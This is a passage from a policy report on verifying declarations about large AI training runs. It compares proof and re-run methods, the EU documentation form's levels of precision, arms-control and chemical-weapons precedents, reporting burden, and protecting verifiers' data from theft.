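The verifier could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. Suppose the run had a million steps of 50 million tokens each. Proving 300 of them would cost 30% as much as the run, or about $25 million. If all 300 proofs were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the steps were false. But 1% of this run is 500 billion tokens, far more than anyone would need to hide a collection of virus sequences. The cost estimate assumes that proving full training costs no more, relative to the original work, than proving small add-ons.

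Proofs about a finished model are closer to practical use. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques, so they prove test results instead. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a 512-token text, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. Such a proof could support a declared loss or test score, but it wouldn't show what data or how much compute went into the model.

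Methods for proving that a finished model ran correctly have improved quickly. An earlier system needed 0.39 seconds per token to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed a text correctly. Xia and colleagues cite a company, Attestable, that reports 0.019 seconds per token for a 31-billion-parameter model, although the two figures are not directly comparable.

Most of these proof systems require the developer to reveal the architecture, because the equations depend on it. The proofs also use whole numbers, while chips normally train with rounded decimals, so Liang and colleagues prove results for a converted copy of the weights. To match a proof to the weights saved on a chip, a verifier would need the proof to reproduce the chip's exact rounding, which is still an open problem.

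### What a declaration can ask for now

The table shows how far each method has come and which entries it could cover.

| Method | Entries it could cover | New hardware | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Any entry, but only to show that it hasn't changed | None | Usable now |
| Transcript with approximate re-runs | Compute, data, architecture, method | Checking cluster; logging on the chips | Works in small experiments; can be fooled |
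| Exact re-runs | The same, including small changes to the data | Checking cluster | Shown for a public model with 1.6 billion parameters |
| Confidential computing | Data, code, weights, test results | Recent chips, possibly redesigned ones | On sale; not secure enough against a hostile state |
| Jointly guarded cluster | Any file the developer brings in | Small cluster and a shielded room | Designs only |
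| Zero-knowledge proofs | Test results; small fine-tuning steps | None essential, but large memory helps | Too slow for a full training run |

With a working checking cluster, a declaration could reasonably demand more. Suppose a verifier wants to know whether the imaginary run stayed below 10^26 FLOP. The developer would bring the weights, full dataset, code and checkpoints into the guarded room. The cluster would check their hashes, count the parameters and tokens, repeat some segments of the training and release only the words "below the threshold". The developer would declare far more than Annex XI requires, but the verifier would not learn even the exact compute total. The check would also have a good chance of catching a developer that trained on 100 trillion tokens and declared 50 trillion.

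Baker and colleagues say that before states could rely on this, engineers would have to build clusters that both sides can secure, and researchers would have to develop tests for code and data designed to pass a re-run. They suggest starting with pilot projects, then having leading security experts attack the designs before mass production.

A declaration can still prepare for these methods. It could require a hash of the code, settings and planned data before the run, a hash of each checkpoint during it, and a promise to keep the files for a fixed number of years so that the verifier can apply better tests later. The stored files would need strong protection, because anyone who stole them would have the model and nearly everything needed to make another.

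Until a verifier can test those files in private, it can't use the hashes to check whether the declared number of active parameters, amount of data or training method is accurate. It has to see the evidence for those entries or take the developer's word for them.

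## Who should see each entry, and how exactly should it be stated?

Until a verifier can test files in private, it has to see some entries openly. How much this disclosure harms the developer depends on who receives the entry and how precise it is. "Between 30,000 and 100,000 chips in the Midwest", for example, is much less useful to a saboteur than an exact count and a street address.

### Four possible recipients

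Publishing an entry permanently reveals it to everyone, including competitors, but it also lets journalists, academics and satellite analysts check it. A home government can keep an entry secret, demand the logs behind it and punish lying, but other countries have little reason to accept that government's word that a run complied.

An international secretariat can compare all the declarations and report a conclusion without passing on the figures. But its staff come from the member states, and some may be loyal to a rival of the declaring state. A rival state that receives the entries directly doesn't have to trust anyone else's conclusion, but it may share what it learns with its companies or armed forces.

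Belfield would share security details, and sometimes the exact location, only with trusted recipients such as the home government. He thinks companies would hardly mind publishing who will test a model, since they usually reveal this after training. For the dates, compute, data and expected capability, Belfield describes the commercial harm and public benefit of publishing but doesn't decide who should see them. Competition law probably wouldn't prevent companies from publishing these entries or giving them to a government. The legal concern is that a few competitors might share them privately with each other.

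MIRI (2024) proposed three levels of secrecy in its comments on the abandoned BIS reporting rule. The highest would cover "algorithmic secrets", such as a method that lets models learn much faster, and probably the location of the weights and cybersecurity details. MIRI would protect algorithmic secrets as carefully as weapons designs. The middle level would cover evaluation results, which could go to selected agencies and trusted partners. The lowest would cover general information that could do little harm. MIRI's examples don't include the compute total, the dates or the number of chips, the entries a verifier most needs to check a compute limit.

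### How the EU varies the precision

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* is part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act. It marks each item for up to three recipients: the Commission's AI Office, national authorities, and companies that build products on the model. Some facts go to more than one recipient at different levels of precision. The table shows the minimum precision for the imaginary run, assuming all the model's 200 billion parameters are active.

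| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.0 × 10^11 | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
| Training tokens | 5.0 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^13 | — |
| Training time | 40 days; 2 million H100-days | 1 to 3 months | — |
| Compute | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Order of magnitude | — |
| Energy | 42,000 megawatt-hours | 42,000 megawatt-hours | — |

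The form requires more detail about hardware than Annex XI of the Act does. An H100-day is one H100 chip working for a day, so dividing 2 million H100-days by 40 days gives an average of 50,000 chips. The 2 million and the 40 are both rounded, so the true average could be from about 33,000 to 71,000.

The energy entry partly defeats the rounding of the compute total. National authorities receive the compute only to its order of magnitude, but the energy to two significant figures. An official who guessed that the developer used H100s, at about 1 kilowatt each, could calculate that the run took 42 million chip-hours. At the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, that means 3 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP. This does little harm inside the EU, where the authorities have a duty of confidentiality. A treaty between rivals would have to make them round related entries together, so that one entry doesn't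 reveal what was rounded off another.

"Order of magnitude" is also ambiguous. A developer could report 6 × 10^25 FLOP as 10^25, the power of ten in the figure, or as 10^26, the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale. A range with stated endpoints avoids the problem. The extra digit for the AI Office also adds little useful precision, since the European Commission accepts compute estimates that are off by up to 30%.

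According to the *Transparency Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web copy of that part of the code, the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose each time it requests items from the form, and may request only what is strictly necessary. It can also make requests on behalf of national authorities. The code encourages companies to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it.

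Companies that build on the model receive the items marked for them without having to show that they strictly need them. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII*, which reproduces the legal minimum for these companies, includes the architecture, the number of parameters and the type and origin of the data, but not the compute or training time. This selection reflects what a customer needs to build a product. A verifier checking a compute limit needs the compute and training time, and little of what the annex lists.

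Under the code, developers of the most advanced models also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, while the public gets at most a summary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### One compute total, stated three ways

The developer in the imaginary example could declare the run's compute as 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, as a range from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26, or as "above 10^25". The table shows what a competitor could calculate from each if it already knew that the developer used 50 trillion tokens, paid $2 per chip-hour and ran its chips at 40% utilisation.

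| Declared compute | Active parameters | Cost of the run | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 200 billion | $84 million | Whether the hardware records give about the same total |
| 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 100 to 333 billion | $42 million to $140 million | Whether the records put the run outside the range |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | At least 33 billion | At least $14 million | Only whether the run passed 10^25 |

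An entry of "above 10^25 FLOP" is enough to show that the European threshold applies, but it can't help enforce an upper limit because it would be equally true of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Giving a verifier only the range makes some lies harder to catch, though the range does set an upper limit. Suppose the exact declared figure is 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the top of the range is 10^26, but the run really used 1.2 × 10^26. A measurement that came out 25% too low would give 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is inside the range but 50% above the exact figure. The verifier would therefore have a reason to ask questions only if it had the exact figure.

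A treaty could give an entry's exact figure to a few inspectors and a range to everyone else. The ends of the range should match the thresholds in the rules. A range from 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, for example, would leave it unclear whether a limit of 10^26 applied.

Here too, dates can let readers work out a figure that was rounded. The imaginary 35-day run passes 10^25 FLOP after 5.8 days. If the declaration gave that date along with the start and end dates, a competitor could divide 35 by 5.8 and conclude that the whole run used about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. This assumes a steady pace and no long pauses, which is a fair guess for most large runs. A version for wide circulation could give only the month of each event.

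### Chemical weapons declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent because its inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), also visit private companies with trade secrets. The treaty divides chemicals into three lists called schedules, and how precise a declaration must be depends on the chemical's schedule.

Schedule 2 chemicals are dangerous but have some industrial uses. For each site that handles more than a set amount of one, the state declares the address, the production capacity of each plant, and the total amount the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the past year. Other member states can ask for a list of the sites with their owners, addresses, main activities and chemicals, but they don't get the current amounts or the capacity. For sites that once made these chemicals for weapons, other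 states can also see the quantities, dates and capacity.

Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. Even the OPCW receives only a range for how much of each chemical is produced. The treaty text on FAS's website lists five ranges, the lowest being 30 to 200 tonnes and the highest more than 100,000 tonnes. Most span a factor of five to ten, about as wide as a range from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

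A treaty on training runs could similarly require an exact compute total for the largest runs and a range for smaller ones. It could also set a lower threshold for declarations than for inspections, as the convention does. A state has to declare most of the more dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals above 100 kilograms, but routine inspections start at 1 tonne. If developers had to declare runs above 10^25 FLOP and inspections started at 10^26, a developer just below the inspection threshold would already have declared its figures. A developer that hid a larger run to avoid inspection would be omitting a run it was clearly required to declare.

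The convention's inspection limits would be harder to copy. A Schedule 2 site normally receives at most two routine inspections a year, each lasting up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Repeating 1% of the imaginary run on a checking cluster of 1,000 chips would take about two and a half weeks. Inspectors could collect the files in 96 hours, but the cluster would need to keep running after they left.

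The OPCW also has three classes of confidentiality, which an OPCW (2008) handbook lists as Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. The class depends on how much damage disclosure could cause and how much advantage it could give someone else. By those criteria, an unpublished training method would belong in the highest class and the month a run ended in the lowest.

Under the treaty, states can designate the information they supply as confidential, and a cautious government could designate all of it. The treaty limits the effect of these designations by listing the items that other states may receive. An AI treaty would need a similar list, because otherwise the secretariat might hold thousands of entries that it could not show to anyone.

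### Missiles, plutonium and training runs

New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had no secretariat, so each side sent data directly to the other until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Every missile and heavy bomber covered by the treaty had its own identifier, and the two governments exchanged updated lists twice a year. Inspectors could visit a base and compare the identifiers there with the list.

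Chip serial numbers could work in a similar way, though on a much larger scale. New START limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, while the imaginary run alone used 50,000 chips. An identifier also proves less for a chip than for a missile, because the treaty limits the missile itself, whereas a listed chip could have been used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

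Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also suggest from these treaties that satellite monitoring of data centres would work better if states agreed to exchange data and not to interfere with the observation. For example, states could promise not to build roofs over cooling equipment just to hide it.

Nuclear safeguards depend on inventories. A facility that handles plutonium reports its opening stock, deliveries and shipments. When the operator later measures the stock, inspectors can check the amount missing:

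material unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − measured stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 50 and ships 30, it should have 120 left. A measured stock of 118 means 2 kilograms are unaccounted for, because of measurement error or theft. In addition to the site's own records, the IAEA routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections, as Wasil and colleagues note.

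The same subtraction works for chips, and a verifier can recount them if the result looks wrong. It can't recount chip-hours, because after a chip has been used overnight for a secret run, the only evidence is whatever the chip, the power meter or the network recorded.

A thief can also copy a model and leave the original in place, whereas stealing plutonium leaves less in the store. An inventory of declared models therefore can't show how many copies exist or who has them. A copy of the imaginary model's weights would fit on a 400-gigabyte drive.

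The arms-control precedents support sending a verifier numbers and locations. They give much less support for sending a training run's code, data and weights, because those files would let a thief reproduce the model, whereas a list of missile identifiers doesn't help a spy build a missile.

### How much paperwork is involved?

BIS estimated in its Federal Register notice that the proposed rule would cover between zero and 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. With five, it is 1,000 hours each.

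Industry groups considered this estimate too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), citing a survey of its members, said a report would require work from lawyers and from the teams that run the computers, build the models, test them and forecast demand. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, reached the same conclusion from its members' experience. Neither group gave its own estimate of the hours.

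Filing seems to cost little compared with a training run, even if BIS badly underestimated the hours. At $200 an hour, 333 hours cost about $67,000, or 0.08% of the imaginary run's $84 million cost. Ten times as many hours would still cost less than 1%. Belfield's argument that companies already hold the facts is persuasive for entries like the dates and the chip count. As the Chamber points out, the facts may be spread across many teams, but a company that files regularly could collect most of them as the work happens.

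The European form also looks manageable. Its recommended lengths for written answers add up to about 3,000 words, plus the figures and tick boxes. Companies that sign the code must keep the documentation up to date and retain old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. This excludes the cost of storing checkpoints or repeating training, which would be far more expensive than filling in forms.

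Deadlines might bother companies more than the number of hours. Under the BIS draft, a company would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer a follow-up question, unless it got an extension. SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and the Chamber wanted them once a year. MIRI thought quarterly reports were about right but wanted an extra notice, for example within a week, when a company unexpectedly decided on a large run. The extra notice seems more useful than frequent routine reports, because the hypothetical 35-day run could start and finish between two quarterly filings.

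SIIA also warned that asking for too much could overwhelm BIS with information and make the reports less useful. That is a good reason to leave out entries that nobody plans to check. But SIIA wanted companies to have more room for explanatory answers, which would take officials longer to read and be harder to compare.

### What if someone robs the verifier?

A database of declarations would attract spies. Suppose a hacker has a 5% chance each year of breaking into each of 15 companies, and the same chance of breaking into the verifier. If the verifier holds copies of the companies' secrets, each company's annual risk of losing them rises from 5% to almost 10%. A single theft from the verifier would also expose all 15 companies.

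BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. SIIA objected to the plan for companies to report by email, because sending an encrypted file in one email and its password in another gives both to anyone who gets into the inbox. It cited recent breaches of government-held data and recommended an isolated system with strict limits on who could copy anything out. MIRI expected foreign states to try to steal the information, but argued that its sensitivity should not excuse weak reporting.

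The case for sharing an entry with governments is stronger for some entries than for others. Governments need the compute total and the dates even if a thief might get them, and a leak of those would hurt a company without giving away its model. Training code is far more valuable to a thief, and few officials would have any use for their own copy.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to leave sensitive plans and photographs locked up at the site. A developer could likewise keep its code, data and checkpoints in a sealed store on its own premises and give the verifier only hashes.

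The convention also requires the OPCW to collect only the minimum information necessary and, where possible, to store it in a form that doesn't directly identify the facility. Staff see confidential information only if their job requires it. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is given access to its confidential information, so it has time to object. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

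Some information needs protection for much less time than other information. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires its classification system to account for how long secrecy is justified. A planned completion date could become public once the model is on sale, while a training method might stay valuable until competitors discover it themselves.

This precedent is weakest on what happens after a leak. The OPCW's director-general can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution, but the organisation isn't liable for leaks by its employees. An AI company that lost a training method worth hundreds of millions of dollars would want more than that. If the member states paid for a compensation fund, they would have a reason to keep the verifier's security strong, though it could be very hard to prove that a competitor got the method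 from a leak rather than working it out independently.
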